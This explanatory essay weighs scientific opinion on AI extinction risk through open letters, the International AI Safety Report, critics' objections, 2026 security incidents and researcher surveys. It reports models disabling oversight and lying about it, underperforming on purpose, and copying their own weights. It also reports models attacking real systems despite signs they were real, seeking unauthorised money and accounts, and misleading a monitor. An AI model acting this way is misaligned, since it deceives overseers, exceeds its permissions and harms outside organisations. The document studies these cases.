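In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to step in if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed, and the total eventually passed 30,000, but no laboratory paused. The organisers did not check names properly at first, and false signatures appeared, including one for LeCun. The letter raised the risk of losing control of civilisation, but also propaganda and lost jobs, so people could sign it without fearing extinction.

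The May 2023 statement addresses extinction most directly. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, explains in *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to make this easier. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the heads of several AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming out" and said that many researchers had worried in private, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

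The same article quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement self-serving hype that distracts from harms AI is already causing. This criticism has some force against executives who signed the statement and kept building AI, but much less against university professors, who had nothing to sell.

The third statement, from October 2025, contains the strongest demand, a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute organised this statement too. According to the Center for AI Safety, it soon had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Religious leaders, politicians from the left and the right, and Prince Harry also signed.

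The introduction to the statement mentions extinction, but only at the end of a list that includes economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. Someone could therefore sign because they oppose superintelligence for putting people out of work. The demand is also open to interpretation. Russell, who signed, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, which matters a great deal because they disagree so much.

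Hinton and Bengio have since signed more specific warnings. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 they joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper arguing that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Good made the same argument in 1965, but some of the paper's co-authors work at companies that are trying to automate the research. In October, some 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

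### What a signature shows

A signature on the 2023 statement about extinction doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent could sign it, but someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably sign it too, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths, which is more than enough to make something a global priority. Reports that "hundreds of experts believe AI will kill us all" therefore go well beyond what the signatories said.

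Signatories also select themselves. Organisers approach people they expect to agree, those people tell their friends, and nobody counts those who decline. If the field has 20,000 active researchers, 350 signatures come from fewer than 2 per cent of them, even if every signatory is a researcher. The others may disagree, may agree but dislike the wording, or may never have seen the text.

A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Hinton did not sign the March 2023 letter. He was still at Google, and later said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. A count of worried scientists based on the letter would have missed the most famous of them.

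A single sentence signed by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Zhang is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist believes in extinction risk, or that only people who sell AI do. The May 2023 statement is better evidence against these claims than the 2025 one, despite having a tiny fraction of the signatures, because it is about extinction and a much larger share of its early signatories work on AI.

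### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to a collective scientific assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chaired the second edition, published in February 2026, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers on a team of more than 30. Its advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and from the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

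Its contributors held differing views. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts the case for catastrophe. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed drafts, though the writers had the final word. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a hundred experts warning of extinction.

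They report that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible, and attribute this to different expectations about the capabilities, tendencies and deployment of future systems. They give no probability of their own, and conclude that there is too little evidence to tell whether the worrying behaviour of present systems would lead to a loss of control.

They are more definite about the laboratory evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied to a new server what it took to be its own code and weights, the learned connection strengths that make up a model.

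But these were artificial settings, and the models often failed at basic things, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power or keeping track of long tasks. Loss of control would require a system to combine many such abilities in the real world, over a long period, while people tried to stop it. The writers therefore judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but noted that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

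That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of the following summer. Bengio has since told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI, but he is using the words more loosely than his own report does, since control could still be recovered. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was still able to add safeguards, although Ma reports that some further hacks took place after that.

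## Which leading scientists reject the warning, and why?

Some of the scientists who reject the warning are as distinguished as those who give it. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. According to *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), the journal Science has called Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, "the most influential computer scientist". Some critics think today's AI is too limited to threaten humanity, while others would object to the warning however capable AI became. Progress during 2026 has weakened the objections that rely on AI's limits, but not most of the others.

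### Yann LeCun and the limits of language models

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks the industry's main approach will not produce human-level AI, and that engineers will know how to make it safe by the time they can build it.

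That approach is the large language model (LLM), which learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. LeCun argues that systems learn too little about the physical world from text. He wants them to learn from video, sound and other data until they have a "world model", which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

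LeCun has also made a mathematical argument against LLMs. A model writes an answer one piece at a time, and each piece has some chance, *e*, of sending the answer off course. If the model can never recover from an error, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 pieces, that chance is less than 1 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. If the model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Since 2024, companies have trained models to check and revise their work before answering, so the assumption no longer describes them well.

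Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts in 2025. That March AAAI, whose 2009 panel had dismissed fears of an intelligence explosion, published a report on the future of AI research, along with a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reported that about two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia and just over half were in North America.

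The question was about a method and did not mention danger. Someone could believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect one next year. Stuart Russell contributed to the report and criticised the "vast investments in scaling", as TechSpot notes, yet he is one of the best-known scientists warning of extinction. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach, since companies keep changing how they train models as well as making them bigger. In the same survey, 77 per cent of respondents prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

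The panel listed specific weaknesses, which are easier to check than a forecast about AGI. According to The Decoder, AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked a humanlike memory for events, and were poor at causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. The point about planning now looks outdated. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in its security tests, Anthropic describes models that worked on a single exercise for 10 to 34 hours.

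Forecasts about mathematics, another hard test of reasoning, varied widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a handful of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at only 30 per cent. If AI solves one by then, someone who initially trusted both groups equally should favour the more confident group by 2.7 to 1, and by more if the solution comes early.

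LeCun has changed how he describes AI's limits. In May he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). By October he was saying in Seoul that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as Park (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24. Those exceptions are large, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. An AI system that was bad at physical tasks might still be able to design its own successor, which is all that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

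Part of LeCun's case still holds, because a proof in mathematics does not show that a system understands the physical world or can go on learning from experience. He also points to a long history of AI researchers expecting human-level machines too soon. Sarma and colleagues mention some support for this. Forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though this finding comes from a small set of predictions.

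### Will safe designs come first?

LeCun expects human-level AI eventually, and his company is trying to build systems without the weaknesses he sees in LLMs. If it succeeds, his calm will have to rest entirely on his confidence in safe design. A machine that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses those that best serve its objective is also closer than a text predictor to the machine Russell fears.

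LeCun proposes building guardrails into an AI system's objective. The system would score each possible plan by how well it did the task, and subtract a large penalty if the plan broke a rule, such as one against injuring people. It would then avoid harmful plans, provided it predicted their results correctly and the rules covered everything that mattered. LeCun adds that the desire to dominate others evolved in social animals and is not part of intelligence itself.

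Russell answered the point about domination in a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to dominate or survive, because it could not then fetch the coffee. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. Russell considers choosing the safeguards the hard part, because designers would have to anticipate everything a more capable machine might do.

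Scientists on the two sides disagree mostly about how many mistakes people will have a chance to correct. LeCun said in Seoul that AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft, and that progress is too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and take over. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. The same method could work for AI if its failures are small at first and people notice them. It would fail if a system behaved well until people could no longer correct it, as Bostrom feared, and gradual progress alone does not rule that out.

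LeCun told Axios that people should ignore the heads of AI companies because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He has an interest too, since his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion for an alternative to LLMs. But the company does not explain his opinion, because he had already dismissed the extinction scenario for years while working at Meta, which was building LLMs.

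### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton give a different reason for calm. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do so. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories, for example, needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to change their layout. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to make AI spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

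Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However well a system plans, it can affect the world only through the accounts, money, machines and authority it has access to. They argue that people can therefore keep control by limiting that access and by monitoring and auditing systems, without first solving alignment. They reject the scenario in which a machine destroys humanity by taking an instruction too literally, because such a machine would have made similar mistakes in minor jobs and nobody would then have trusted it with a major one.

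LeCun agrees with them about the pace. He told Axios that nothing about AI is "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions, and that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains.

Better models do little to weaken this objection, because a hospital does not change its procedures when a computer proves a theorem. A more serious problem for it is that AI developers use their own models long before anyone else does. One of the models in Anthropic's security incidents was an internal research model. If AI systems took over much of the work of AI research, capabilities could grow very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy was still adopting older products. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would then protect people less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

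In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several co-authors of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They differed greatly on how likely it was to arrive soon. The two groups also tend to favour different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and they warn that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

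### A scenario nobody can test

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun against Bengio and Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. She considers extinction scenarios speculative and doubts that they are coherent. In her view, intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can increase while a machine's goals and common sense stay the same. She argues that a machine able to outwit humanity should also understand that nobody wanted it to carry out an instruction by killing people.

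Hinton's distinction between understanding and caring answers part of Mitchell's argument, since a con artist can understand his victims very well without caring about them. The argument works better against the machine of popular accounts, which follows instructions too literally, than against one that knows what its designers meant and pursues something else.

Jordan told Cerf that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it is "very, very harmful" when it dominates discussion. He also says that none of the steps in Hinton's argument is credible. In Jordan's summary, Hinton argues that scientists have worked out how the brain works, can copy it in silicon, and will get exponential growth by combining what all the copies learn.

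Jordan's summary is not quite fair to Hinton, who thinks digital networks learn differently from brains. Developers also routinely train large models by pooling what many copies have learned. Jordan's objection to the last step is stronger, because nobody has shown that pooled learning leads to runaway growth.

Marcus concedes more than Jordan does. He thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, though he doesn't believe they are trying to take over now. But he argues that even if they were superintelligent and hostile, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone worried about extinction do this well. He found the explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, unconvincing.

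Worried researchers often reply that a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. A prediction can indeed be reasonable without the details, but chess has fixed rules, and beginners have lost to grandmasters many times. Nobody has seen a conflict between people and superior machines, so nobody knows how large an advantage the machines would need to wipe out a species that lives on every continent.

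One group of researchers examined what it would take for AI to cause human extinction and described the results in Scientific American. In one scenario, an AI system makes the planet uninhabitable by having factories produce extremely powerful greenhouse gases. A few hundred megatons would be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic people make each year, but the system would have to evade international monitoring while arranging the production. The researchers concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging" to carry out. Their work supports Marcus's point that causing extinction would be difficult, but it also counts against the view that extinction by AI is physically impossible.

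Biologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about AI systems that could copy themselves with variations and so evolve by natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that such evolution would be a grave threat if uncontrolled, but thinks a paper on the subject overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

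That is a good answer to anyone who demands proof before acting. It is less helpful for deciding how much to do, because people cannot judge whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the damage is. Worried researchers may not intend their numbers to be used for that. Axios points out that inside an AI laboratory, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Critics are right that such a number is not based on measurement, but neither is a critic's estimate that the risk is practically zero.

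### What the academic papers leave unstated

Speculation is common in the scholarly literature as well. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic publications in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and catastrophic risk. They removed duplicates and papers that hardly dealt with the subject, then examined the remaining 81 for assumptions.

Almost none of the papers discussed what a dangerous AI would depend on in the real world, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. The papers generally took steady growth in capabilities for granted. Many treated results in games and benchmarks as signs of general intelligence, though a system can do well on a test without having the broad ability the test is supposed to measure. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, and tended to assume that machines would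 acquire these as their performance improved.

Bareis and colleagues also object to the many probability estimates. One author estimated a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as somebody built it. Another paper speculated that progress in language-based agents could reduce the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look precise and make their authors look like experts on the future.

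A few papers did examine the assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. He pointed out that hardware was improving more slowly than before, each research advance tends to take more effort than the last, and the laws of physics limit how far any system can go. Under these conditions, Good's series of improvements would fade out instead of exploding. But companies can also make progress by buying more chips and using them more efficiently, and growth that eventually stops could still leave people far behind. Thorstad's objection is therefore a stronger argument against an endless explosion than against machines that surpass us.

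The review shows that much of this literature is careless, but some of its criticisms do not apply to the main argument for extinction risk. For example, Wiener's bottle factory was not conscious, and Russell's robot resists being switched off only because it calculates that waiting has no benefit. The criticism about chips and institutions is more serious, because a takeover would need physical resources that people currently control.

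Bareis and colleagues do not report how many papers made each assumption, so readers cannot tell how common the faults are. Their databases also omit most of the books, reports and online essays that develop the argument, and they admit that critics seem to publish elsewhere too. They conclude that the scenarios are "wishful worries" more than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because an assumption that nobody has defended may still be true.

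### The harms that AI already causes

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms from AI and the people responsible for them. In 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they wrote with two colleagues, had already warned about biased output, the environmental impact of training and the power of the companies involved. It also described language models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning.

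Bender thinks the fear comes partly from mistaking fluent text for thought. "We're imagining a mind that isn't there," she told National Geographic. According to the magazine, many experts think AI does not have to be sentient to be disruptively smart. The models' new results in mathematics are strong evidence against the comparison with parrots if it means that they can only recombine what people have already written. The comparison could also mean that models have no inner life. The results don't refute that, but the argument for extinction risk doesn't require models to have one.

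Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also traced the fear to a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Their history helps explain who funded and promoted the idea in recent decades, but it is less relevant to Wiener, who published his warning before most of those movements existed.

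A June 2023 editorial in Nature, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, made the best-known version of the complaint that doomsday talk is a distraction. It said that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to have it first, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editorial quoted Amba Kak, the institute's director, who said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

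People who fear extinction can accept much of this. Good worried about the same kind of race in 1998, and many of today's worried scientists are asking for more regulation. Kak's criticism also applies less to the signed statements now, since religious leaders and politicians signed the October 2025 one alongside technologists. But it still applies to press coverage that treats a handful of company staff as the only people who understand AI.

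Philip Ball takes the point about expertise further, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. If he is right, LeCun's view also deserves less weight, because he has worked in the industry for years, and Russell's deserves more, because he has spent his career at a university.

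Researchers have run experiments to test whether one worry crowds out another. Governments, at least, have not stayed focused on extinction. Brookings notes that international AI conferences emphasised safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. Brookings supports spending most effort on urgent harms, provided that policymakers understand the longer-term threat.

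The distraction argument does not depend on how capable AI is, so advances in AI cannot refute it. But it can't show on its own that the fear is unfounded, because attention to the danger would not be a distraction if AI had a substantial chance of killing everyone. Critics who make this argument also need one of the other objections to show that the chance is small.

### The incidents of 2026

The security incidents of summer 2026 gave both sides real cases to argue about as well as hypothetical ones. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The Claude models had been told that they were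 in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected.

LeCun blames the people who built the tests. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan calls the incidents "bad engineering practices" and says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

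Anthropic at first took a similar view and described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that their targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers went back to the records, changed the evidence in front of the models and reran them from the same point. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, wrote more often that harm was possible but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

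The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier part of the task. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards interpretations that let it continue, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

The other models behaved somewhat better. One stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, although it kept going in most of the reruns. Another identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised, and was much less likely to attack when the researchers added signs that it was not.

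LeCun and Jordan are right about the engineering, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents. But a leak does not explain why a model that had reached a real company's systems carried on when there were signs that the company was real. It also does not explain a separate test, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

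LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked is also an odd reason for reassurance, since Wiener feared a machine would do exactly that. To complete its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money and accounts that nobody had given it, a small example of the subgoals Hinton describes.

But the assessment doesn't support more dramatic interpretations, such as a plot against humanity. The models were reckless in carrying out their assigned task, but Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated with one another, hid what they had done or had any goal beyond the exercise. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Bengio's concern about agents that coordinate and avoid detection must therefore rely on other incidents, such as OpenAI's.

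Later results also fit more than one view. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. LeCun could fairly say that developers found a fault and reduced it, as engineers normally do. A worried researcher could answer that Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the fault, and that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident because the model's own reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as if nothing real were at stake.

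Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that built the models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play the incidents down, but it also supports slowing the development of frontier AI, which serious incidents make easier to justify. It has therefore given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff so that METR can run its own investigation.

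## What do AI researchers answer when asked for a probability?

Most AI researchers have never signed a statement about extinction, so surveys are the best way to find out what they think. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace has led since 2016. Its latest wave, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a report from Grace's research group, AI Impacts, summarizes their expectations of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

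The 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and has drawn much of the public criticism. Its final results appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 per cent, or at 10 per cent in one version of the question.

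### Who gets the questions

For the 2023 wave, the team collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and about 18,500 of these worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. The 2022 wave went only to a random half of the people who had published at two of the six venues, and 738 responded, a rate of 17 per cent. The first wave, in 2016, had 352 respondents.

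Anyone who had published at one of these venues could be invited, and a doctoral student's answer counts as much as Hinton's would. ESPAI therefore shows what working researchers in general think, rather than leading ones in particular. That may not matter much here, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

Few respondents were specialists in AI risk. Only 10.3 per cent said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

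### Four questions about catastrophe

Each respondent randomly received one of three questions about extinction. The broadest is about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version adds a time limit to the broadest question.

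Nearly everyone also answered a question about the long run. The team told them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided a probability of 100 per cent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
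|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause involving AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, any cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effect "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Because the survey allocated questions at random, only about a quarter of respondents saw the hundred-year version, and some readers concluded that most people had skipped the subject of extinction. In October 2025, Grace corrected this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics. About 95 per cent of respondents answered one of the three extinction questions, and 97 per cent answered the question about the long run.

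None of the four is about extinction alone. AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. It is inaccurate to report that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction, because their answers also cover outcomes they consider about as bad.

### Why the mean is three times the median

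The researchers' median answer to the broad extinction question was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for a study of an audience at Harvard. An invented example shows how the two can differ so much. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 80 per cent, the median, or midpoint of the ordered answers, would be 5 per cent, because the two middle answers are both 5. The mean would be 16.8 per cent, which is the total, 168, divided by ten.

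The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical researcher thinks, because the mean is sensitive to how worried the most worried people are. In this example, eight of the ten answers are below the mean. If the most worried person's answer fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the mean would fall to 10.8 per cent and the median would not change.

A median of 5 per cent means that at least half the researchers put the chance at 5 per cent or more. People sometimes misreport it as "5 per cent of researchers think AI could wipe us out", which confuses the size of the risk with the number of people who believe in it. In the invented example, six of the ten researchers put the chance at 5 per cent or more, and eight put it above zero. In the real survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a chance of at least 5 per cent.

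The answers also varied too much for 5 per cent to be called the opinion of the field. Most respondents (68 per cent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least that much to an extremely good one. Many researchers apparently think advanced AI could go either very well or very badly, and don't claim to know which.

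### Did the publicity of 2023 frighten them?

Researchers' estimates did not rise as media coverage grew, which is evidence that their fears did not come from journalists or campaigners. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which reports that year's survey of machine-learning researchers, gives a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, the same as in 2016. The next survey took place in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the two open letters about pausing AI and preventing extinction. The median was still 5 per cent, while the mean had fallen from 14 to 9 per cent and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent had fallen from 48 to 38 per cent.

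During the same period, respondents brought forward their forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. They had clearly noticed the progress in AI, but neither it nor the publicity made them more afraid of a catastrophe. This is good evidence that the press did not create the worry among researchers, though it doesn't show what did.

The 2023 survey covered more venues, but researchers who had published in the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else. Five per cent is a convenient round number for "unlikely, but not negligible", so people could become somewhat more or less worried without changing their answer. The median chance given to an *extremely good* outcome did fall, from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022.

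In 2023, Grace's team asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower speed and 39 per cent a faster one. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023, but the surveys asked different questions, so the two results don't measure a trend.

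### Do they accept the argument?

A researcher could answer 5 per cent out of general caution, without believing any particular story about how AI becomes dangerous. Grace and colleagues therefore also asked about steps in the argument for AI risk.

One question described the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and so speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents were more cautious about a specific result. The median chance they gave that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent within two years of machines matching people, and 60 per cent within thirty years. The typical respondent therefore took rapid self-improvement seriously but expected it to take decades.

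The team also summarised Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Forty-one per cent of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

They were more doubtful that AI systems would seek power. Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median estimate below 50%. Hinton's argument about subgoals depends most on this trait. However, the researchers were far from unanimous in doubting it.

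Another result supports part of the media-hype claim. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44 per cent of respondents answered "to a large extent" and 11 per cent "almost entirely". But a researcher in this majority could still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

### Would the researchers who didn't reply have answered differently?

About 85 per cent of the people the team contacted never took part. One reader commented under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

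A response rate of 15 per cent is not unusual. An earlier analysis of 199 surveys suggests that about 10 per cent is normal for an invitation list of this size, and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 per cent. Even with a normal response rate, the results could be badly biased, but only if people's opinions affected whether they replied.

Grace's team took several precautions against this. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". After a pilot showed that payment brought in more replies, they paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering any questions. Those people could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third.

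AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent, which is the best evidence that the headline figure isn't the result of activists rushing to take part. The check is less useful for detecting the opposite bias, because this group excludes researchers who have thought hard about the risk and dismissed it. If those researchers stayed away, the estimates would be too high, and this would not be visible in the replies.

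In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Two of the 12 who answered had stayed away to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Grace doubts that such objectors make up as much as 10 per cent of non-respondents. Ten per cent would be almost 1,600 people in the 2023 wave. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent, the share of researchers who put it at 5 per cent or more would drop from 58 to about 53 per cent, and the median would stay the same.

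A broader tendency would have more effect. Suppose half of all AI researchers would answer 5 per cent or more, and they are 1.4 times as likely to reply as the other half. They would then make up 58 per cent of respondents, the share the team found. Response rates do differ by roughly this much between some groups. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, though they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them would have raised the result.

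The true median could therefore be somewhat lower than 5 per cent. But about 1,570 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and over 1,000 gave it at least 10 per cent. That is several times the number of people who first signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the team did not choose these researchers for their opinions. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is zero, the worry is not confined to a few famous scientists.

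### Do the questions produce the answers?

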